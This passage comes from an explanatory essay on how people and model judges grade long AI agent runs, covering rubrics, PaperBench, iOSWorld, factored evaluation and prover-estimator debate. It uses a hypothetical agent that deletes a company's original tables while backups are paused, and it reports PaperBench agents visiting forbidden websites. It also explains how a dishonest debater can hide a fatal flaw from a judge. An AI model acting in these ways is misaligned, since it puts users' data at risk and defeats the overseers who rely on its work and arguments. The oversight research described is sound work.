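| The agent compared the copies with the originals before deleting anything | 15 | Order of steps 46 and 47 | Pass |
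| The old tables are gone from the old server | 15 | Response at step 47 | Pass |
| The application runs on the new server and passes its tests | 25 | Test results | Pass |
| Every statement in the final report is true | 10 | Report at step 60, checked against the record | Pass |

The run scores 100 out of 100. The criteria follow from the brief, a judge can observe each of them, and none repeats another. But none of them gives a judge any reason to mention the backup.

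Any of three additions would expose the fault, but they differ in what they catch and what the author has to foresee:

| Added criterion | Original run | Run that restarts the backup at step 59 | What the author has to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the run, an active backup job covers the new database | Fail | Pass | A migration can leave a database without backups |
| Before deleting the old tables, the agent confirmed that a current backup of the new database existed | Fail | Fail | Deleting the originals is dangerous if no other copy exists |
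| The agent restored every setting it had changed temporarily, or reported that it had not | Fail | Pass | An agent may change a setting for convenience and forget it |

The exact wording of the first addition matters because a criterion requiring only "an active backup job" would pass a job that still pointed at the old, empty server. The second addition also catches the version in which the company's data is unprotected for twelve steps.

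The third doesn't require the author to think of backups. It would work equally well for a disabled firewall or a paused email queue, so it suits an author who knows agents better than databases. But it gives more work to the judge, who has to find every temporary change in the transcript before marking the criterion.

All three are easy to write for someone who already knows about the fault. The author also has to foresee how serious the fault is. If the new criterion adds 10 points to the original 100, a run that fails only that criterion still scores 100 out of 110, or 91%, unless the aggregation rule lets one failed criterion fail the whole run.

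It makes sense to end the rubric with an open question, such as "Did the agent do anything, or leave anything undone, that the client would object to?", so that judges can record faults the author didn't expect. Judges will answer this less consistently than they count rows. If they do find a new fault, the author can add a criterion for it and regrade the earlier runs, so that the same criteria apply to every run.

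### A rubric with thousands of criteria

Research projects need far more criteria than the five that may be enough for a database migration. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Reproducing one paper would take a human expert at least several days. The agent submits its code with a script that runs the experiments, and the benchmark runs this script on a fresh machine before grading.

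Each paper's rubric is a tree. The top item states that the agent has reproduced the paper. Below it are broad requirements, which divide into narrower ones until an expert who knows the paper could check each in less than 15 minutes. In one rubric, a branch runs from "the necessary methods" to the model's architecture, then to one of its networks, and ends with the requirement that this network sort rewards into 32 bins as the paper describes. Judges mark only the items at the ends of branches, called leaves, as pass or fail. The score for each higher item is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

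Some leaves concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper, so an agent that writes correct code but fails to run it still gets some credit. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, with 69 in the smallest and 1,963 in the largest. In the largest, 1,815 leaves concern whether some part of the experiments ran, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

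Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's original authors checked it after several rounds of internal review. The process took many tens of hours per paper. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. They acknowledge that different rubrics for the same papers could have been just as valid.

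Grading was also expensive. In early trials, an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. To compare costs, the researchers assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200, against about $66 for a model judge built on o3-mini. In a test on five papers, that judge matched the human marks on an average of 83% of leaves. The researchers treated the human marks as correct, so the test doesn't show how often two experts would agree.

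Grading only the criteria that are cheap to check saves money, but the scores may be a poor guide to the full results. Starace and colleagues offer a version of the benchmark that grades only the code, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. One agent, built on OpenAI's o1, had scores on this version that correlated only weakly with its scores on the full benchmark (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

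The tree also assumes that a requirement is met whenever everything below it is met. This assumption can fail, as it did with the first database rubric, where the run passed all five criteria and still left the company's data at risk. Having a paper's own author check the tree makes such gaps less likely, but Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes.

The rubrics cover what the agent submitted, not how the agent produced it, so an agent that copied the original authors' code could have scored well. The researchers therefore searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites and reviewed the matches by hand. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

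### Four graders and a model judge

*PaperBench* shows what a detailed rubric costs, but not whether people apply criteria more consistently than they judge whole runs. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) had people do both. In this benchmark, agents operate a simulated iPhone that holds a fictional user's messages, payments and travel plans. Its 133 tasks have an average of 8.4 criteria each. A coding agent drafted the tasks and criteria, and people then carried out every task by hand. They corrected 44 of the 175 candidate tasks, some of which had criteria that no agent could have met.

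Four people divided 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 among themselves. They marked each criterion as pass or fail and judged whether the whole run succeeded. Jang and colleagues compared these marks with those of a model judge, GPT-5.4 Mini. The disagreement counts in the table below are calculated from the accuracy they report for each grader.

| Grader | Runs | Runs where the grader and model disagreed | Kappa for whole runs | Criteria | Kappa for criteria |
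|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 8 | 0.64 | 397 | 0.72 |
| B | 28 | 2 | 0.84 | 248 | 0.67 |
| C | 27 | 1 | 0.92 | 232 | 0.67 |
| D | 26 | 3 | 0.77 | 217 | 0.69 |
| All | 128 | 14 | 0.77 | 1,094 | 0.69 |

Each person's agreement with the model, measured by kappa, ranges from 0.64 to 0.92 for whole runs and from 0.67 to 0.72 for criteria. Each person graded different runs, so nobody knows whether two of these graders would have given the same run the same marks. The narrower range for criteria therefore gives little support for Jang and colleagues' interpretation that people judge criteria more consistently than whole runs.

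Despite the narrower range, agreement with the model was lower on criteria than on whole runs for three of the four graders and for the group overall. Part of that gap comes from kappa's correction for chance agreement, which is larger for criteria because people passed about two-thirds of them. Without that correction, the graders and the model agreed on 89% of runs and 86% of criteria.

The range for whole runs may be wide only because there were so few runs. Grader C disagreed with the model once in 27 runs, and a second disagreement would have lowered kappa from 0.92 to about 0.84. The criterion figures are based on hundreds of marks per person, so one disagreement barely changes them.

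The results are more useful as a guide to wording criteria. People and the model agreed on all 27 criteria about a tap or selection, but disagreed on about 15% of those about what the agent had reported or answered, which need more interpretation. The pattern isn't perfect, since they also disagreed on 11.5% of criteria about opening an app.

Criteria should also state when they must be true. Jang and colleagues tried a second version of the model judge, which looked at each screenshot separately and passed a criterion if any one seemed to satisfy it. This version wrongly passed 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole run. A judge that worked this way would pass "a backup job is active" in the database run, because the job was active until step 12.

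### The halo effect

A person who marks the criteria and the whole run together may not judge them independently. If the run seems successful, they may mark a doubtful criterion as met. This is the *halo effect*, in which a general impression makes the scores on separate criteria more alike. Researchers have studied it in essay marking for decades.

*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) analysed 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. Each of 80 trained raters had given every essay an overall score and ten separate scores for qualities such as complexity, logic and willingness to communicate. Agreement between raters was low, but it was highest for the overall score, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 against 0.17 to 0.28 for the separate qualities. Among the 12 most consistent raters, agreement was roughly twice as high, and the overall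 score still ranked first.

The separate scores also added little information beyond the overall score. After the researchers adjusted the averages for how strict each rater was, the overall score correlated at 0.98 or more with the scores for complexity, logic and willingness to communicate. One rater's overall score predicted the group's complexity score slightly better than the same rater's complexity score did (0.76 against 0.74). Researchers call such scores redundant because any one of them largely predicts the rest.

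A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would real differences in ability, since people who write complex sentences often argue well too. The raters were also told to give the overall score first, which may have strengthened any halo effect. The data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

However, one rater's separate scores did give some information about an essay's particular strengths and weaknesses, though not reliably. The researchers also tested whether a single rater could identify the qualities in which an essay was unusually weak or strong compared with its own average. On a scale where guessing would score about 12 out of 100, raters averaged 31 for weaknesses and 35 for strengths.

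According to earlier research reviewed in *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?* (Bannò, Vydana and colleagues, 2024), holistic scoring is faster, takes less mental effort and generally produces higher agreement. But raters may weigh the parts of an essay differently without saying so, or pay more attention to its strengths than its weaknesses. Analytic scoring makes raters apply explicit standards and gives learners something to work on. Seßler and colleagues cite research on school essays that found no significant difference in objectivity between the two approaches, and describe analytic marking as more rigorous and less prone to error. They add that the evidence is sparse and covers very different ages and types of text.

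The argument from speed is weaker for a long transcript. Ten extra scores add a lot of work when a marker can read an essay in a few minutes, but marking five criteria adds little to the hours a judge has already spent on a transcript, provided that it doesn't require another full reading. Diagnosis is also more valuable, since the company needs to know what to repair.

The halo effect probably also occurs in people who grade transcripts, although nobody seems to have measured it. A judge who has seen the agent compare row counts carefully may assume it was just as careful with everything else. To reduce this risk, the judge can cite a step in the transcript for each mark, because it is hard to cite evidence for a backup that doesn't exist. A judge with several runs to grade can also mark one criterion for all of them before moving on to the next, though this means returning to each transcript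 several times.

### Whether splitting a rubric improves agreement

If people mark essays more consistently with one overall score, splitting the rubric might at least help them agree with a model judge. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this on student essays written for three different assignments and on short answers in which a language model had to follow instructions. They compared human scores from existing datasets with scores from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The table gives Kendall's tau, the measure of how closely two rankings match, between people and GPT-4o:

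| Material | One overall score | Separate criteria | Separate criteria with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay assignment 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.55 |
| Essay assignment 4 | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Essay assignment 6 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.68 |
| Following instructions | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Splitting gave no consistent gain. It mostly helped on the first assignment, and Huynh and colleagues suggest this was because the overall rubric there was unusually complicated. On the other assignments, the overall score generally did as well or better, and it also did better for following instructions. The results for Llama were also mixed.

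The columns aren't fully comparable. The overall essay rubrics came with examples, and different people gave the overall and separate essay scores. For the first assignment, one rubric also excluded conventions such as spelling, which the other scored. The model's scores on each criterion were compared with people's scores on the same criterion, so the table shows whether they agreed about organization, for example, but not whether either was right.

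How the model received the criteria mattered more than splitting them. When GPT-4o answered all the questions about following instructions in one request, tau was only 0.17, compared with 0.46 when it answered each one separately. It leaned heavily toward "yes" when the questions were combined. Huynh and colleagues suspect that earlier answers influenced later ones, which would resemble a halo effect. People might respond differently, but the study didn't test them.

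Adding examples and context to the separate essay criteria always improved GPT-4o's agreement with people, usually by a statistically significant amount. A rubric for human judges could do the same by describing, for each criterion, one run that passes and one that narrowly fails. For the backup criterion, the narrow failure might be a run where the agent restarted the job but left it pointing at the old server.

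## Dividing a run among judges who each see only a part

Even with a rubric, someone has to read the run. Reading the research run in *Transect* would take one person roughly four months of full-time work. A hundred people could divide it and finish in less than seven hours each, but none would see more than about 1% of it.

*Factored evaluation* means dividing an evaluation among judges who each see only a part, then combining their answers. In OSWorld-Pro, by contrast, annotators labelled single steps but could see the whole run. An annotator who has read the whole database run can mark step 47 as an error because of what happened at step 12, whereas in factored evaluation the judge of step 47 may never have seen step 12.

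The main studies examined whether people could supervise AI systems on work too large for any one person to check, using film reviews, novels, physics questions and mathematical proofs. None of the studies described here tested people judging agent transcripts, so they can suggest what might go wrong when a transcript is divided, but not how often.

### Film reviews judged one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organization Ought tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims and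 supporting each with short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to rebut each step.

Participants judged each step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Some saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought decided whether a step passed by comparing a chosen percentile of their estimates, such as the median, with a threshold. A claim passed only if every step did.

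Ought tested three versions of each argument. At depth 0, participants saw only the main claim. Depth 1 added quotes, and depth 2 added subclaims as well. Nobody could do much at depth 0. The median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when participants had to guess, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. The table shows the results at the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true:

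| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. The depth-2 judges did better, but they rejected more than half of the true claims. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, so the method would probably do worse on new arguments. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55%, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Ought doesn't claim that depth 2 was better than depth 1, and some of the depth-2 judges had more text to read.

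The settings mattered so much because people disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. The average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the experts considered the claim false.

Ought examined the errors at a middle setting, where the judges accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In 8 of the 9 false claims, judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But no subclaim showed that the reviewer wanted the *politics* to spread, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could rebut only with quotes, so they had no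 way to point out that this evidence was missing.

Other errors came from missing context. Quotes about "kids" and "brats" seemed to support a claim that a film was about high-school activists. Someone who had read the whole review would have known the characters were older, since one had graduated from college. But the evidence was scattered through the review, and rebuttals were limited to about 200 characters of text.

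The experts' own mistakes contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections of true claims. In 6 of the 12, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing what makes a film innovative without calling it innovative, and no short quote would convey the effect.

Ought lists several reasons for caution. Its own employees wrote the arguments, knew the purpose of the experiment, and picked claims that suited a two-level argument. The reviews were only about a page long. Many participants judged more than one step of the same argument, although Ought excluded their estimates if they said they had learned too much from the other steps. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results. Wei Dai commented there that he thought they were not very conclusive and that he could find no later update.

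The judges in the experiment saw only pieces of the review, but the experts who chose those pieces had read all of it. If nobody can read the whole of a long agent run, either a model has to choose the excerpts or each judge has to take a fixed stretch.

### Books summarized in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels. Their software cut each book into about 200 fixed passages of a few hundred words. The model summarized each passage, then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary remained. People taught the model by writing their own summaries and by choosing the better of two that it had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text was other summaries, so the people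 judging at those levels did not see the book itself.

This saved people a lot of time. A person needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. Most of the saving came from having people work on a sample of the tasks while the model did the rest. Dividing the book did not by itself save much reading, since reading all 200 passages at 2.5 minutes each would still take more than eight hours. The summaries at each level also make errors easier to trace, because a reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can follow it back to the original passage.

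Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 new books in full and rate the final summaries from 1 to 7. More than 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5 and more than 5% scored 6, but their average score was well below that of the human summaries. The model's final summaries also scored lower than its summaries from any of the smaller tasks, which people had judged only against their direct input.

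Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. If the model misreads a passage, the mistake goes into the text that the next level summarizes. A judge who compares the new summary with that text will find that they match, so every later judge can approve a summary that is wrong about the book.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks a character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model took it as a marriage proposal. The final summaries also often read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues warn that this method may lose an early clue in a mystery, whose importance only becomes clear later, or signs of growing resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The paused backup resembles the early clue. If the summary of steps 11 to 20 left it out, nobody at a higher level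 would know it had happened.

### How every part can pass while the whole fails

The main objection to factored evaluation can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Each judge sees one part of the run and either passes or fails it.
2. The run passes if all its parts pass.
3. Some faults lie in the relation between parts, so that each part could just as well belong to a sound run.
4. A judge passes any part that could belong to a sound run.

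It follows that a run with such a fault will pass.

The database run shows that such faults exist. Suppose that six judges read ten steps each, and that two sound runs each differ from the faulty one in a single step. The agent turns on continuous backups for the new server at step 5 in the early-backup run and at step 40 in the late-backup run. Steps 1 to 10 of the faulty run match those of the late-backup run, and steps 11 to 60 match those of the early-backup run. Each judge is therefore reading steps that also appear, word for word, in a sound run, so none of them can find the fault, however carefully they read.

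One response is to make the judges stricter, but a judge who failed steps 11 to 20 because of the paused backup would also fail the early-backup run, where the pause did no harm. Most replies to the objection instead involve letting judges see more than their own part, or report more than a pass or a fail.

Language models have a similar difficulty combining correct parts. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that tested models on questions that depend on several smaller ones. Even when the models answered all the smaller questions correctly, they got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time. This result doesn't show how often people would do the same.

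### Flaws that nobody can locate

Anyone who sees steps 12 and 47 together can explain what went wrong in the database run. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder case. In its debates, two people argued for different answers to a physics question, and a judge without their expertise decided between them. The debaters broke their arguments into smaller claims so that the judge could settle the dispute by examining a small part. But a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find, although both knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

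They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows its prime factors, although a quick test shows that it has some. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below a certain number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could factor the number. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument.

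Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could see that factoring is much harder than running the test. But in the physics debates, they found no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could undermine them too.

Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 200 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 10 of them has a 5% chance of finding the false one. Estimating how likely each step is to be correct doesn't solve the problem either. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 200 independent steps should give the whole argument only a 13% chance of being free of errors (0.99²⁰⁰), even if every step is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust a divided argument if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or if it would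 take many flaws to overturn it.

Most of a transcript records actions rather than an argument, but a research agent's conclusions may depend on hundreds of decisions about data and code. An experienced reviewer might be sure that a result is too good to be true but unable to find the bad decision. If an expert with the whole record can't find it, giving each decision to a different judge would not help.

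### Notes, requests and a judge for the connections

The simplest way to address the objection is to pass information from one judge to the next. Wu and colleagues did this for their model by adding summaries of earlier passages to each new one. Judges of a transcript could pass along a running list of temporary changes, like the one a single judge might keep. The judge of steps 41 to 50 would then know that the backup was still off when the agent deleted the tables.

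This would catch the fault, but the judges would have to work one after another, which removes much of the advantage of having many. And if the judge of steps 11 to 20 leaves out the pause, no later judge can add it without rereading those steps.

Judges could also ask for more context. Wu and colleagues suggest that errors might have built up less if people could have consulted the book when a summary was confusing. They did not try this, because their models could read only a limited amount of text and looking things up would have made the task harder for the people too.

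Reppert and colleagues had some success with a related method, though for language models rather than people. Their system answered questions about scientific papers by dividing each question into smaller ones. When it gave a wrong answer, a developer looked for the part that had failed, then gave that part more context or divided it further. The system described the placebo in a medical trial with 65% accuracy, compared with 25% for a simpler system, and was also more accurate on two other tasks. But the developers had the correct answers, so they could see which papers the system had got wrong. A judge who reads only steps 41 to 50 has no correct answers to check against and must think to ask about backups.

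Another option is to add a judge who looks only at how the parts fit together. Under Barnes and Christiano's debate rules, a debater can accept all of an opponent's claims and still dispute whether they support the conclusion. But a judge assigned to this could still miss a gap. Some of Ought's participants had much the same job when they judged a main claim from its subclaims, and they missed the gap in the argument about the Chinese ban.

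What this judge notices depends on what the judge asks. "The agent paused a backup" and "the agent deleted the old tables" don't contradict each other, so a judge who only looks for contradictions between the six reports would find none. A judge who asks whether the company could recover its data is more likely to notice the problem, but only if at least one report mentions the backup. If none does, the judge can still notice that nobody has said whether a backup exists and send the question back.

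### Prover-estimator debate

A debate between AI systems could help a human judge find connections between distant steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change that one system defends and another attacks. The dispute narrows until it depends on one fact, such as which version of a library the live system uses. A person can check that fact without understanding the rest of the code. Debaters narrow the dispute because the full argument, in a form people can judge, may be too long even for the AI system to write out, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

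In the database run, the attacking system could read all 60 steps and point to steps 12 and 47. The judge would then read those two steps and search for a restart. But this works only if the attacking system can find the fault, so it would still fail against an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the attacker doesn't have to find the fault in a claim. One system, the *prover*, divides the claim into subclaims. The attacker, called the *estimator*, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and label its probability too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimates. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

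Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random and says that its probability is too low, it has a 90% chance of being right and gaining 0.1, and a 10% chance of being wrong and losing 0.9:

average gain = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Hiding the flaw therefore earns the prover nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep the prover's average reward low, even if neither can locate the flaw.

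An honest prover also needs to be able to win, and the proof of this requires two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, and the argument must be *stable*. This means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If no subclaim has more than a probability ε of being different from the truth, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

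where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. By contrast, an argument that needs all of its 60 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 60. In the worst case, a doubt of one in 60 about each subclaim is enough to overturn it.

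A defence of an agent's run could easily be unstable in this way, because one forgotten backup is enough to make the run unsafe. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, so it would tend to fail good runs rather than pass bad ones. The prover might find a more stable argument, such as showing that several independent attempts to restore the data had succeeded, instead of defending every step the agent took.

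Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this result but did not test it with people or language models. It applies to averages over many questions, which may be enough to train an AI system to answer honestly, but a company with one database needs the right verdict on one run. The proof assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct, which is optimistic given how much Ought's participants disagreed. The July 2026 version corrects an error that the definition of stability caused in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

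### Whether the work divides at all

Some sceptics of *problem factorization*, the broader idea of solving hard problems by splitting them among people who each have little context, doubt that better rules will be enough. They accept that some work divides well, as on an assembly line, where someone has already worked out how the parts must fit. But a judge given ten steps of an unfamiliar transcript has no such plan. A general method also has to divide every smaller problem it meets, and it can fail if even one of them can't be divided without losing something important.

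Sceptics also point out that coordination is hard in ordinary organizations, where people often don't know which of their facts a colleague needs. Similarly, a careful and honest judge of step 12 may not know that the judge of step 47 needs to hear about a backup.

One answer is that judges with no stake in the verdict wouldn't have the conflicting interests, such as competition for credit, that cause many problems in organizations. This addresses deliberate distortion, but it doesn't help the judge of step 12, who has nothing to hide. Another answer is that a large evaluation can devote much of its effort to coordination, with some judges only comparing reports. How well this would work is uncertain, since those judges depend on what the reports contain.

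The sceptical case is also weaker against grading than against problem factorization in general, because a grader only needs a method that suits the runs at hand, not one that can divide every possible task. Wu and colleagues leave open which kinds of task can be divided, and the answer may well differ between, say, a batch of unrelated customer requests and a database migration. If an agent handles 50 separate requests in one run, a judge who reads all the work on one request probably has most of the context needed to grade it.

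A grader can also divide a run by subject instead of by time. If each judge gets ten consecutive steps, different judges see step 12 and step 47, but a judge who receives every line about backups would see that the agent stopped the backup job and never started it again. This judge could skip most of the 33 copying steps. Someone still has to choose the subjects beforehand and find all the relevant lines. Some faults will involve two subjects. In the version of the run where the agent turns the backup back on at step 59, the backup judge sees that the agent paused the backup and later resumed it, and the deletion judge sees that the agent checked the tables before deleting them. Neither can tell that the agent deleted the tables while the backup was off.

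## Combining part grades into an overall grade

Any division of a run into parts requires an aggregation rule, which combines the part grades into one overall grade. This rule determines whether good work in one part can make up for a failure in another. For example, the same part grades can give the database run an overall grade of 0.8 under one rule and 0 under another.

### Six rules applied to one run

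Suppose a judge marks the run on five subgoals, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent copied the tables (1), checked the copies (1) and deleted the old tables (1). It left no backup job running (0), but it got the application working (1). In the formulas below, s₁ to sₖ are the marks for k parts.

| Rule | Formula | Database run | Can success elsewhere offset a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
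| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k | 0.8 | Yes, and every part counts equally |
| Weighted mean | w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ, where the weights add up to 1 | 0.4 if the backup has a weight of 0.6 and the other parts 0.1 each | Yes, at a rate that depends on the weights |
| All-must-pass | 1 if every part passes, otherwise 0 | 0 | No |
| Minimum | The lowest of s₁ to sₖ | 0 | No, only the worst part counts |
| Product | p₁ × … × pₖ, where each p is the probability that a step is correct | 0, treating the marks as probabilities | No, and every doubt lowers the result |
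| Veto | 0 if there is a severe fault, otherwise the mean | 0 if a missing backup counts as severe, otherwise 0.8 | Only if the failure is not severe |

A mean works well when each part has some value on its own. If the agent had been given five unrelated customer requests and failed one, 0.8 would be a fair grade for the run. For the database run, 0.8 is misleading because the missing backup endangers everything the agent achieved on the other four subgoals.

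Giving the backup a large weight is an awkward way to fix this. An agent that does nothing leaves the backup job running, so it scores 0.6, while the agent that did the migration scores 0.4. With a veto, the idle agent gets 0.2 and the other gets 0. But someone has to decide beforehand which faults are severe, and a mistake about one of those faults can change the whole grade.

All-must-pass avoids that decision by failing a run for any fault, even a trivial one. The minimum and the product differ from all-must-pass only when marks can fall between 0 and 1. If a run scores 0.9 on four parts and 0.5 on the fifth, the mean is 0.82, the minimum is 0.5 and the product is 0.33. A run that scores 0.5 on all five parts has the same minimum, although it is clearly worse.

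Multiplying the marks makes sense only if they are probabilities and the steps are independent. A mark of 0.9 for tidy documentation, for example, is not a probability. The product also shrinks as the number of parts grows. A judge who is 99% sure of every step would give 0.90 to a run of 10 steps and 0.55 to a run of 60, so the rule penalizes long runs and runs split into many parts.

Aich and colleagues define *failure score retention* as the largest share of the marks that a run can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. It averaged 0.95 across 60 rubrics written by human experts, so a run that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight lost about 5% of the marks on average. Much of this is arithmetic, since failing any one of 20 equally weighted criteria loses exactly 5%. Long rubrics therefore deduct little for each failure unless the rubric's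 author adds a veto. Aich and colleagues did not study vetoes or other rules that do more than add up marks.

A grader who only needs to rank runs can avoid weights. Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and higher on at least one. This rule, *Pareto dominance*, requires no assumptions about how criteria trade off, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, if one run lacks a backup and another has lost a table, neither dominates. A single doubtful mark can also undo a ranking.

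### How false alarms accumulate

If one failed part can sink a run, so can one grading mistake. Suppose that a judge wrongly marks 2% of sound steps as faulty, and that these false alarms are independent. For a sound run of 60 steps,

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent. If every step must pass, about 70% of sound 60-step runs would be rejected. To keep this below 5%, the judge could wrongly fail at most about one in 1,170 sound steps. If it graded five parts instead of 60 steps, a 2% error rate per part would reject just under 10% of sound runs.

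In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because a judge who misunderstands the software may flag several steps for the same reason. If they clustered completely, so that a sound run had either 60 false alarms or none, the rule would reject only 2% of sound runs. With most judges, the rule would likely reject between 2% and 70% of them.

Averaging the step grades would keep a false alarm from failing the whole run, but it would also keep a real fault from failing it. A sound run would have 1.2 false alarms on average and score about 0.98. A run with one fatal step and no false alarms would score 59/60, which is also about 0.98.

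Having a second judge check every flagged step works better. If both judges make false alarms independently at the 2% rate, they will both flag a given sound step with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and only about 2% of sound runs will fail. The second check adds little work, since an average sound run has just over one flagged step. However, both judges must now recognize a real fault for it to count. If each independently recognizes 80% of faults, together they will confirm only 64%.

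### When averaging helps

Averaging is more useful when each part grade is a little too high or too low at random. Let *v* be the variance of the error in one part grade, which is the average squared error if the errors are zero on average. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors in any two part grades. For *k* equally noisy grades,

error variance of the mean = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The formula comes from adding up the errors. The variance of their sum is *kv*, plus *rv* for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs of grades. Taking the mean divides this variance by *k*².

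| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean of ten grades | Typical error, if one grade is typically 10 points out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1v | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 0.55v | 7.4 points |
| 1 | v | 10 points |

If the errors in the grades have a correlation *r* of 0.5, the mean of ten grades has an error variance of 0.55*v*, where *v* is the variance for a single grade. Two independent grades would do better, at 0.5*v*. Adding 90 more correlated grades would reduce the variance only to 0.505*v*, because it cannot fall below *rv*. The halo effect produces correlated errors of this kind, so ten grades from one judge with a favorable overall impression may contain much less information than they seem to. A grader who wants to gain from averaging should first try to make the grades more independent, for example by giving some criteria to another judge.

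Averaging also can't remove an error that all the grades share, such as a flaw between parts that none of the judges could see.

### The case for a formula

Judges who have graded the parts could also combine the grades in their heads instead of using a formula. Psychologists have compared the two methods for decades, mostly for predicting how well people will perform. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that experts are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them.

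His clearest example is a study by Einhorn (1972). Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each, and then rated overall severity. All the patients later died. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long they survived, but a statistical formula based on the coded features did predict survival. The comparison favours the formula somewhat, because its weights came from the survival times, while the doctors were rating severity. Still, the doctors had recorded useful information that was missing from their overall ratings.

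A formula can do well even without weights derived from known outcomes. Dawes compared judges with a formula that gave every factor equal weight, and with one whose weights statisticians had fitted to some cases and tested on others. The table shows how closely each set of predictions correlated with the outcome:

| What the judges predicted | Judges (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
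| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students, by judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
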